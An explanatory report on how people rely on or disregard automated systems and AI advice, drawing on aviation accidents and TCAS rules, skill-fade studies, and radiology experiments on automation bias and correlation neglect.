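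In the final report, BEA criticised the assumptions behind the safety system as well as the crew's actions. The system assumed that pilots would first control the aircraft, then diagnose the fault and then find the right procedure. On flight 447 the failure of the first step made the others impossible. BEA issued 41 safety recommendations, many of them about recorders, searches and air traffic control. On training, it recommended regular practice in handling stalls at high altitude and simulator sessions with real surprises. For the cockpit, it asked European regulators to consider:

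- a dedicated warning when the computers detect a fault of this kind;
- a visual stall warning to accompany the sound;
- a flight director that needs a pilot's action to return, and that disappears or gives appropriate commands during a stall warning.

It also asked European and American regulators to evaluate a requirement for an angle-of-attack display.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described this kind of handover 26 years earlier. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) mainly considers industrial plants where a computer handles normal operation and a person takes over when something goes wrong. She argued that designers who regard people as unreliable automate everything they can and leave people the tasks they can't automate. The operator must then watch the automation and take over if it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

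Even a motivated person cannot watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can take over the watching, but someone must then notice when the alarm fails. Checking the computer's decisions is harder than watching if the plant installed the computer because it decides better than the operator.

Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. A once-experienced operator may overcorrect, and then be unable to tell whether the plant's odd response comes from the fault or from his own clumsiness. Since he takes over only when something is wrong, he needs to be more skilled and less busy than usual. He also needs to know how the process works, and people retain that knowledge by using it and seeing the results. He needs to know what the process is doing now, too, and Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before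 their shift to find out.

Operators of the most reliable systems may therefore need the most training, because they get the least practice in normal work. Bainbridge also warned that the first generation to supervise an automated plant could rely on skills learned from running it by hand, which later generations would lack.

Much of this fits flight 447. In the 30 days before the accident, the pilot flying had logged 61 hours but made only two take-offs and one landing. Long-haul crews normally leave the cruise to the autopilot, so he probably flew few of those hours by hand. The captain returned to the cockpit 2 minutes and 46 seconds before the crash, which left him no time to work out what had happened.

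The comparison fits less well for the two co-pilots' understanding of the flight. Both were in their seats and had been discussing the weather, the temperature and the route, so they were generally attentive. But they do not seem to have realised how close the aircraft was to a stall. In cruise, an increase of about 1.5 degrees in the angle of attack was enough to trigger the stall warning, and no instrument displayed that angle.

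Bainbridge suggested regular practice on the real process or in a simulator. For failures that leave a little time, she proposed a first response rehearsed well enough to give operators time to think. Air France had such a response, a set of pitch and thrust values that pilots memorized. But under its manual, crews were to use these values when they doubted the speed readings and the flight was dangerously affected. A crew therefore had to diagnose the problem before using a response meant to give it time to do so.

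Redoing all the machine's work is a poor way to keep in practice. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which operators underrelied on a computer aid by needlessly redoing its work. They went on making the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload, so the aid made overall performance worse.

### Which skills fade

Bainbridge's paper argues from examples and does not measure how quickly each skill fades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested hand-flying separately from the thinking that goes with it. They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation the pilots could use. With only the autopilot off, pilots could still follow the flight director's commands. They had to work out what to do from their instruments when the flight director was off too. According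 to the Flight Safety Foundation, the researchers measured how often pilots deviated significantly from the correct speed, altitude or course.

Werfelman (2015) reported in *Use It or Lose It* that pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising instrument failures. Casner told Inside Science that maintaining such a mental picture of the flight was "flat-out intellectual work". Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at this work.

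These results support Bainbridge's concern about knowledge and diagnosis more than her concern about manual control. But the experiment included only 16 pilots and compared them at one time instead of following them over years. It cannot show how much skill each pilot had lost, or whether mind-wandering caused the poorer performance. The pilots had also learned to fly by hand before they came to rely on automation, so the results are weak evidence about people who never acquired the skill.

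The pilot's abrupt movements of the stick on flight 447 look like a failure of manual skill, which Casner and colleagues found largely intact in their study. But the co-pilots had never trained in hand-flying at high altitude, where the aircraft responds differently and the margin before a stall is small, so they could not have forgotten how to do it.

The best-known evidence of skill loss among users of AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera. They look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such a system at the end of 2021, and their doctors then did some examinations with AI and some without. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months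 after the change with those done in the three months before it.

| Examinations without AI | Patients | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After the centres introduced AI | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so doctors working without AI found adenomas in about a fifth fewer patients than before. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

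The main criticism is that the study compared different patients at different times. After the change, the date of the examination determined whether a doctor used AI, but nobody randomly assigned patients to the periods before and after the change. The total number of examinations also rose sharply, so doctors may have been busier or more tired. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they found without it before the change. Chance could explain that gap, but so could something else that reduced detection after the change, both with and without AI.

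Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have searched less carefully because they were used to a system that pointed things out, and if so, their performance might recover soon after they stopped using it. The study did not test this. Its results are a good reason for hospitals to monitor doctors' unaided detection rates, but they do not establish that routine use of AI caused a lasting loss of skill.

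### The 737 MAX

Both Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved MCAS, a function that adjusted the tail to push the nose down when it received a high angle-of-attack reading. It used only one sensor at a time. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, that sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew did not know it existed and had no way of knowing what was moving the tail.

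More practice in ordinary hand-flying would not have filled that gap. Skill still mattered, because another crew had met the same fault on the same Lion Air aircraft the evening before and landed safely after cutting power to the motor that moved the tail. Telling pilots about MCAS was not enough either. Boeing described it to airlines after the first crash, and the Ethiopian crew cut power to the motor, but they were flying too fast to move the tail back by hand. When American regulators let the MAX fly again in November 2020, they required simulator training for pilots and a redesigned MCAS that compared two sensors.

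### What changed in training

Air France began changing its training in the summer of 2009. BEA records that it added a simulator session on unreliable airspeed, including high-altitude flight in alternate law and an approach to a stall. From March 2010, captains had to name the co-pilot who would replace them during a rest, and that co-pilot had to sit on the left and monitor while the other flew. Air France had also started replacing the older type of probe the day before flight 447 took off, and it finished within two weeks of the accident.

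The crash of a Colgan Air turboprop near Buffalo in February 2009 also gave American regulators reason to act. Its captain had responded to a stall warning by pulling the nose up. In November 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required airline pilots to practise recovering from full stalls and from upsets, in which an aircraft unintentionally reaches an extreme attitude or speed. It also required them to practise flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings. Airlines had until March 2019 to comply.

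The European Union made upset training part of airlines' recurrent training in 2016. Since December 2019, it has also required future airline pilots to take an upset course in a real aircraft, where they experience forces that an ordinary simulator cannot reproduce.

These rules fill the gap in the co-pilots' training, but it is harder to prepare pilots for surprise. BEA observed that crews usually knew the simulator exercises in advance and prepared their responses. Pilots who know that a session covers unreliable airspeed do not have to identify the problem themselves, which the crew of flight 447 never managed to do.

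In January 2013, the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand on routine flights when their workload was low, but it set no minimum number of hours. Casner and colleagues' results suggest that the kind of practice matters as much as the amount. A pilot who switches off the autopilot but follows the flight director practises controlling the aircraft, while the computer still works out where it should go.

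## Collision warnings: how aviation dealt with pilots who ignored the machine

The crew of flight 447 disregarded a correct stall warning, which is a form of underreliance. Pilots have made the same error with the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which instructs them to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. After a crew disregarded a TCAS instruction in 2002 and 71 people died, regulators settled in advance which instructions pilots should follow.

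### How TCAS works

Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft apart. TCAS works independently of them, as a last resort if they fail to. It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. It uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's distance, direction and closing speed, and every second it updates the time until that aircraft and its own are closest.

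At cruising altitude, TCAS issues a traffic advisory, a spoken "traffic, traffic", about 48 seconds before another aircraft's closest approach. Pilots should then look for the other aircraft without changing course. If the two are still likely to pass too close to each other 35 seconds before closest approach, TCAS issues a resolution advisory to climb or descend. When both aircraft carry TCAS, their computers exchange data so that one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend". The pilots have five seconds to begin a gentle manoeuvre, usually at 1,500 feet per minute. TCAS can later strengthen, weaken or reverse the advisory, and it announces "clear of conflict" when the danger has passed.

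Suppose two aircraft are at the same height when the advisories sound, and both crews respond after five seconds. Each aircraft will have climbed or descended about 700 feet by the closest point, so they will pass about 1,400 feet apart. If one crew ignores its advisory and flies level, the gap will be about 700 feet. If that crew manoeuvres against its advisory, there will be no vertical gap.

### The Überlingen collision

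On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people were flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on courses that crossed at right angles. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the last minute before the collision.

| Seconds before the collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
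|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | | The controller begins an instruction to descend |
| 36 | Advisory to descend; the captain starts down within seconds | Advisory to climb, just as the pilot pushes the nose down |
| 29 | | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 22 | Advisory to descend faster; the captain complies | Still descending |
| 13 | The crew report their descent to the controller | Still descending |
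| 8 | | Advisory to climb faster |

When the first advisory sounded, the Tupolev's co-pilot, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out that it was an instruction to climb. The instructor in command answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The controller's second call seemed to settle the matter, although he wrongly said the Boeing was to their right. The BFU thought the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

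The controller did not know about either advisory. TCAS did not transmit them to the ground, and his radar picture updated only every 12 seconds. He was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested, a practice his managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance that night had disabled the visual conflict alert on his display and his main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe noticed the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone him. By the time the Boeing's crew reported their descent, he had turned to a third aircraft on another frequency.

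If the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing would have passed several hundred feet below it. TCAS could reverse its advisories only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, but they descended together less than 100 feet apart.

The Boeing's captain had practised responding to TCAS in a simulator a week earlier. None of the Tupolev's crew had, because their airline had no suitable simulator. The difference in training may have mattered, but the two crews cannot be compared fairly because the controller gave an instruction to only one of them.

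Seventeen months earlier, a Japan Airlines crew had also followed a mistaken instruction to descend despite a TCAS advisory to climb. The other aircraft descended too, as its advisory required. The planes narrowly missed each other, and the sudden manoeuvre injured about 100 people.

### Why both crews have to obey

Before Überlingen, the rules did not clearly forbid the Tupolev crew's decision. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets international aviation standards, allowed pilots to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a traffic conflict. The Tupolev's manual described controllers' instructions as among the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional aid, but it also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS advisory. BFU counted such gaps and contradictions among the causes of the accident.

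Individual judgement works badly here because the safe direction for one crew depends on what the other does. Suppose each crew independently does the opposite of its advisory 10% of the time. In 81% of encounters both obey, and in 1% both disobey, which also separates the aircraft. In the other 18%, only one crew obeys, so both aircraft move in the same direction. Either aircraft could safely have descended while the other climbed, but a crew that descends against its advisory is moving towards an aircraft that has probably been told to descend.

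In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller instructed otherwise. A month later, *Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2002), a safety letter from EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic control, advised pilots to follow a TCAS advisory and notify the controller as soon as possible. ICAO amended its procedures accordingly. Pilots must now respond to an advisory at once, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory.

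Engineers also changed the machine. TCAS version 7.1, which the European Union made compulsory for airliners from December 2015, can reverse its advisories when two aircraft climb or descend together at nearly the same height. It also uses the instruction "level off" in place of "adjust vertical speed", which some pilots had misunderstood to mean climb or descend faster.

### How often pilots comply

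Pilots did not always comply with the new rule. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's Going On Up There?*, analysed radar data from nine million flight hours in core European airspace. An advisory occurred once every 6,567 hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every eight years. By their measure, pilots had reached the required vertical speed within eight seconds in only 38% of cases, and in 34% they were moving in the opposite direction.

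The second figure alarmed pilots' and controllers' organisations, but it depends heavily on the method. A pilot who is climbing fast when told to descend may react correctly and still be climbing eight seconds later. EUROCONTROL therefore added a second method that allowed more for large changes in vertical speed. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* reports both methods' results for 1,176 advisories that lasted more than eight seconds.

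| | Original method | More lenient method |
|---|---|---|
| Followed at 8 seconds | 38% | 55% |
| Followed at 12 seconds | 55% | 54% |
| Opposite direction at 8 seconds | 34% | 1% |
| Opposite direction at 12 seconds | 17% | 1% |

Both methods show that pilots often respond too weakly or too late, but their results conflict on whether dangerous responses in the opposite direction are common or rare. Radar cannot settle this, because it records events up to three seconds late and only estimates vertical speed. Flight recorders would be more accurate, but airlines seldom share the data. Earlier radar studies in Europe and the United States found that pilots complied with between 41% and 60% of advisories to climb or descend.

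Pilots themselves report better compliance. In a survey of 3,800 pilots by EUROCONTROL and IATA, the airlines' trade association, pilots reported not following 15% of advisories and responding to 6% in the opposite direction. But self-reports may understate non-compliance, since pilots in the false-fire experiment misremembered what they had seen.

It is also unclear how much danger the weak responses cause. Drozdowski and Michalski found cases in which a poor response greatly reduced the vertical gap, but too few to estimate the overall effect. In 84% of encounters only one aircraft received an advisory, so most did not involve the coordination between two aircraft that failed at Überlingen. Two-thirds of all advisories were to level off. TCAS often issues these when two aircraft are climbing or descending quickly towards assigned heights 1,000 feet apart. The controller has separated them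 correctly, but TCAS issues the advisory in case they do not level off in time.

A pilot who is about to level off anyway may regard such an advisory as a false alarm, though this is a guess, because the radar study did not examine pilots' reasons. Airbus has developed one function that reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace and another that uses the autopilot or flight director to help crews follow them.

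### Rare dangers and false alarms

The Tupolev crew received conflicting instructions, but people may also ignore a warning because earlier ones were wrong. Pilots had this problem with the first ground-proximity warning systems, which American regulators required on large airliners after a crash near Washington in 1974. These systems measured an aircraft's height above the ground directly below it and how quickly that height was shrinking. They could not detect a mountain ahead, and they sometimes gave warnings on normal approaches over uneven ground. Many pilots came to distrust them. In 1983, an Avianca Boeing 747 hit high ground near Madrid after its crew failed to respond properly to the warning, and 181 people died. Previous false alarms may have contributed, but the accident alone cannot show this.

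Even a very good detector gives mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose one flight in 10,000 faces a threat, and a detector catches every threat but also warns on 1% of safe flights. Over 10,000 flights, it will give one true warning and about 100 false ones, so about 99% of its warnings will be wrong. For half of its warnings to be right, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

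A pilot should still respond to the warning, even though it is almost certainly false. If one warning in 101 is true, responding is the better choice whenever a crash would be more than about 100 times as bad as an unnecessary climb, which usually uses a little fuel and takes a few minutes. But it is hard to get people to keep responding after dozens of false alarms.

Later ground-proximity systems compare the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. They can warn of high ground ahead much earlier than the original systems and give fewer false alarms, which gave pilots better reason to trust the warnings. Ordering pilots to obey the original systems would not have reduced the false-alarm rate.

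### Does crying wolf make people stop listening?

In laboratory experiments, people who experience many false alarms often respond more slowly to later alarms or ignore some of them. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. It is harder to find among air traffic controllers, whose screens display an alert when two aircraft may come too close.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five American facilities. They found that 47% were false. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to miss true ones or respond to them late, and those facilities did not have more losses of separation. Controllers often acted before the alert appeared.

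This is good evidence that false alarms need not make experienced staff careless, but it does not show the same for a pilot who hears a ground-proximity warning in cloud. Controllers were already watching the aircraft on radar, so they could judge an alert quickly and did not depend on it to notice a conflict. The comparison also covered only five facilities, and a 47% false-alert rate is far below the 99% in the example above.

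Other facilities have had higher rates. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at American en-route centres were nuisance alerts. They based these estimates partly on whether and when controllers responded, so the figures cannot show whether controllers ignored warnings they needed. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace over 11 months as false. The paper warns that such a system could lead controllers to disregard alerts, but two true alerts are far too few to test this.

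The field evidence therefore does not support a fixed false-alarm rate at which people stop responding. Their response probably also depends on whether they have another way to see the danger.

### When a rule can replace judgement

For TCAS, aviation replaced case-by-case judgement with a rule agreed in advance. This was reasonable partly because TCAS has a narrow function, which engineers can test on large numbers of simulated encounters. Pilots also have only seconds to act, and BFU concluded that they have no better basis for a decision than TCAS provides. The manoeuvre is gentle and brief, so obeying an unnecessary advisory usually does little harm. The other crew may also be relying on the pilots to obey.

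The false engine-fire warning met few of these conditions, because the pilots could check other indicators and obeying the warning meant shutting down a working engine. A rule to obey every fire message would have required pilots to make the same mistake.

The TCAS rule also has limits. A pilot may depart from an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, and ground-proximity warnings take priority because a manoeuvre to avoid another aircraft could lead into terrain. Close to the ground, TCAS stops issuing resolution advisories. An advisory takes precedence over the controller only temporarily. IATA instructs pilots to notify the controller immediately if an advisory requires them to depart from the controller's instructions, and to return to their last assigned height once they are clear of the conflict. Until they report that they are doing so, the controller must not try to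 change their flight path.

American guidance also lets pilots disregard an advisory if they can definitely see the other aircraft and are sure they will miss it. This exception is harder to defend, because pilots can misjudge another aircraft's height, especially at night, or look at the wrong aircraft. The Tupolev crew could see the Boeing, and about half a minute before the collision their navigator said it would pass beneath them. In the survey by EUROCONTROL and IATA, seeing the other aircraft was the main reason for not following an advisory, at 45% of cases.

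## Radiologists: following wrong advice and discounting right advice

A radiologist who receives an AI's reading of an X-ray has time to look at the image herself, unlike a pilot responding to TCAS, and she often knows the patient's history. She has to combine her own opinion with the AI's. In one experiment, radiologists often misjudged breast images when the AI's rating was wrong. In another, they gave too little weight to chest X-ray predictions that were more accurate than most of their own.

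### Wrong ratings on mammograms

Radiologists rate mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, on a standard scale called BI-RADS, whose categories reflect how strongly the image suggests cancer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a category that the researchers had chosen but attributed to an AI. The first ten categories were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

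| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped somewhat, but even very experienced readers got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. On a measure of bias towards suggestions that were too high, inexperienced readers averaged 4.0, moderately experienced readers 2.4 and very experienced readers 1.2.

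The same readers also went against correct suggestions about one time in five. If the percentages in the table apply to the 40 test mammograms, the very experienced readers rated about 71% of them correctly and the inexperienced readers about 62%. A reader who copied every suggestion would have rated 70% correctly. Neighbouring categories can be hard to tell apart, so a wrong category does not always mean a missed cancer.

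Every reading in the experiment came with a suggestion, so the results cannot show how much of the gap came from wrong suggestions misleading readers and how much from right ones helping them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the percentages directly to practice, because the system was simulated.

A smaller experiment did compare readings with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries. Where the AI wrongly marked something as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% of the cases unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Each percentage comes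 from only 30 readings, so a larger study might find that the AI's mistakes affect very experienced readers too.

Another mammography experiment recorded where radiologists looked. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag a cancer. They also looked less often and for less time at those cases. This supports the attention account more directly than Skitka's written scenarios did, at least for omission errors.

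In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and received training on the AI, but they still made poor use of its predictions.

### Accurate predictions that did not help

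For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to diagnose past patients of Stanford's hospital system. The AI, CheXpert, uses a chest X-ray to estimate the probability of each of several conditions. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the case, they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI used.

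For each condition, the radiologists estimated the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Most of them saw each patient only once, but 68 read the same patients both with and without the AI, so the researchers could compare each radiologist's two judgements of the same case. Of these, 33 waited at least two weeks before seeing a patient again, so that they would not remember the AI's prediction. The other 35 read each case without the AI first.

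Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five chest specialists to estimate the probability that each condition was present. They counted a condition as present if the average estimate was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with a panel of experts, who could be wrong. The main results held when the researchers used only cases where the panel's verdict was clear.

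The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, they moved their own probabilities closer to the AI's, shrinking the average gap by 18%. But their accuracy did not improve on average, and they took about 4% longer. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Radiologists did better with the AI's predictions when these put the probability of a condition near zero, and worse when they put it in the middle of the range. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but those who had been confident that the condition was absent did worse. About half of the radiologists (48%) did better with the AI than without it.

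Agarwal and colleagues estimated that someone who combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's judgement as well as possible would be more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. Seeing the prediction could not make such a person less accurate on average, because she could always disregard it. The harm from middling predictions must therefore come from how radiologists combined them with their own judgement.

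### How a reader should combine two opinions

The calculation is easiest in odds. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the evidence occurs in patients with the condition than in patients without it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives the model that Agarwal and colleagues fitted to the radiologists' answers:

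log odds with the AI = b × (log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × (log odds without the AI).

For a rational reader, b and d are both 1. A reader whose b is smaller than her d gives the AI too little weight relative to her own judgement. She can also miscalculate the likelihood ratio by treating the prediction as independent evidence. The ratio should reflect only what the prediction adds to what she already knows, which may be very little when she and the AI have examined the same X-ray.

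In the version of the model that best fitted the data, the radiologists made both errors. They treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgement, and gave it a weight of only 0.26, compared with 0.88 for their own. In two other versions, which assumed that they allowed for the overlap, the AI's weight was 0.25 or 0.53 and the weight on their own judgement was about 1. The finding that they underweighted the AI is therefore firmer than any estimate of how much. The researchers had not registered the model comparison in advance, so the finding that the radiologists treated the two as independent warrants some caution.

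The researchers also checked one of the model's predictions. In 22.5% of readings, a radiologist who ignored the overlap would move her estimate in the wrong direction, and in those readings the AI increased the radiologists' average error by 4.2 percentage points. In another 25.1%, she would move it in the right direction and no further than a rational reader would, and the AI reduced the error by 9.5 points. In the remaining 52.4%, she would move it in the right direction but might go too far, and the AI increased the error by 3.2 points. Weighted by frequency, these effects add up to almost zero, which matches the lack of an average improvement.

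Radiologists were very vulnerable to wrong advice in one experiment and gave advice too little weight in the other, but the two experiments measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues measured the damage on cases where the suggestion was wrong, and giving any weight to a wrong suggestion will do some damage. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weight radiologists gave the advice across all cases, including the many in which the AI was right. The format of the advice may also matter. A radiologist can copy a suggested category, but she has to work out how a probability of 30% should change her own estimate.

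### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose half of a group of patients have pneumonia, and a certain shadow appears on the X-ray four times as often in those patients as in the others. A radiologist sees the shadow and puts the probability of pneumonia at 80%. The AI's prediction is also 80%.

| How she treats the AI's prediction | Odds | Her final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| As a repeat of her own evidence | 4 to 1 | 80% |
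| As independent evidence, with full weight | 4 × 4 = 16 to 1 | 94% |
| As independent evidence, with the weights Agarwal and colleagues estimated | about 4.9 to 1 | 83% |

If the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow, it adds no new evidence, and the probability of pneumonia is still 80%. Among 100 such patients, 20 do not have pneumonia, but a radiologist who gives the prediction full weight as independent evidence expects only about six.

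If the AI's prediction were based on different but equally informative evidence, the correct answer would be 94%. The radiologist in the last row would still answer 83%, because she doesn't distinguish between the two situations. She is slightly overconfident when the AI uses evidence she already has and much too cautious when it uses new evidence. Persuading her to trust the AI more would correct the second error but make the first one worse.

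Ignoring the overlap can even lead a radiologist to move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose she estimates a 90% chance of pneumonia and the AI estimates 60%. They are equally accurate in general, and half of the AI's evidence is evidence she already has. If she treats the AI's prediction as independent, she will raise her estimate to 93%. She should instead lower it to 85%. Her high estimate suggests that the shared evidence favored pneumonia. Since the AI still reached only 60%, the rest of its evidence probably pointed away from pneumonia.

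Agarwal and colleagues found this pattern among their radiologists. On average, the radiologists raised their estimates in response to AI predictions between 20% and 60%, although a rational reader would have lowered them.

### When a more capable AI makes the reader less accurate

The formula behind the 85% comes from *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, an MIT paper by Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026). Correlation neglect is economists' term for treating overlapping evidence as independent. In the paper's model, a person and an AI each have some clues to a yes-or-no question. Overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has, and trust is the weight the person gives the AI's evidence, where 1 is full weight.

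The most accurate arrangement may be the person with the AI, the person alone or the AI alone, depending on these quantities and on how capable the AI is. A person who combined the evidence rationally would never be less accurate than either source. With correlation neglect, she can be less accurate than she would be alone, and a more capable AI can lower her accuracy further by giving her more evidence to count twice. This can happen once the overlap exceeds 1 − trust/2, which is half of the AI's clues at full trust and 87% of them at a trust of 0.26. Some undertrust therefore protects a person who neglects overlap.

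Counting the same evidence twice can have little effect on yes-or-no decisions, because it changes them only when the case is close. Suppose a radiologist is right 84% of the time, and an AI that has no clues she lacks is right 69% of the time. She should ignore the AI. According to the paper's formula, her accuracy falls to 83% if she gives the AI full weight as independent evidence, and hardly changes if she gives it about a quarter of that weight. The false confidence from double counting does more harm when it leads her to stop looking for other evidence, or when a colleague relies on her stated probability.

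*A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, MIT's press release of 30 November 2026 on WebWire, overstates the danger when it says that a human and an AI will do worse together than either would alone if their information overlaps heavily and the human largely ignores the overlap (correlation neglect). In the model, a reader who ignores the overlap can do worse than she would alone, but if she adds the two sources with positive weights, she cannot be less accurate than the weaker one.

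Using a bigger model does not necessarily reduce the overlap between the AI's clues and the person's. If a more capable AI draws more clues at random from the same pool, the expected share that the person already has stays the same. Kong and colleagues recommend training AI to supply what people lack, which could make the pair more accurate even if the AI alone became no better. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which presents a similar model, distinguishes the loss that occurs because repeated evidence is less useful, even to a rational person, from the further loss that occurs when someone counts it twice.

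Kong and colleagues applied their model to data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. AI assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, even though people gave the AI's information only 28.5% of the weight it deserved. Better-calibrated trust would have added about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama. GPT-4o alone would have been more accurate than the people using it.

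These data provide much weaker evidence about correlation neglect. The overlap between people and the AI was fairly small, so the researchers could get only a rough estimate of how well people allowed for it. The radiology experiment is better evidence that professionals make this mistake.

### Giving each case to one reader

If radiologists are bad at combining their judgement with the AI's, a hospital could avoid asking them to. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how best to divide cases between the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They assigned each case based on the AI's predicted probability, and valued the radiologist's time at $10 per patient.

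For cloudy areas in the lungs, the best way to divide cases between the AI and radiologists depended on the cost of a missed diagnosis. If that cost was below $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If the cost was high enough, a radiologist should take part in 51% of cases, in most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI alone did best when the probability it gave was near zero, while radiologists did better than the AI when its prediction was uncertain. If the radiologists had combined the evidence rationally, far more of the cases would have gone to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction.

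The calculation covers one condition at a time, but real patients may have several. It also assumes that radiologists would read as they did in the experiment, although they may read differently if they know they receive only the uncertain cases. Agarwal and colleagues say that the conclusion may not apply to generative AI, and that training or experience might improve how radiologists use predictions. Dividing cases this way would at least keep radiologists in practice at reading without AI, which matters if the decline in the colonoscopy study was a real loss of skill.

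### The Swedish screening trial

MASAI, a large trial in Sweden, tested a more cautious way of dividing the work. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram there. In the trial's AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas, as older computer-aided detection systems had done since the late 1990s. Radiologists still read every mammogram and made the diagnosis.

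*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a trial of the two methods. The researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women between April 2021 and December 2022, about half to each method, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. They then counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

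| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, according to earlier analyses summarised in ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). That is about 1.1 readings per examination instead of two.

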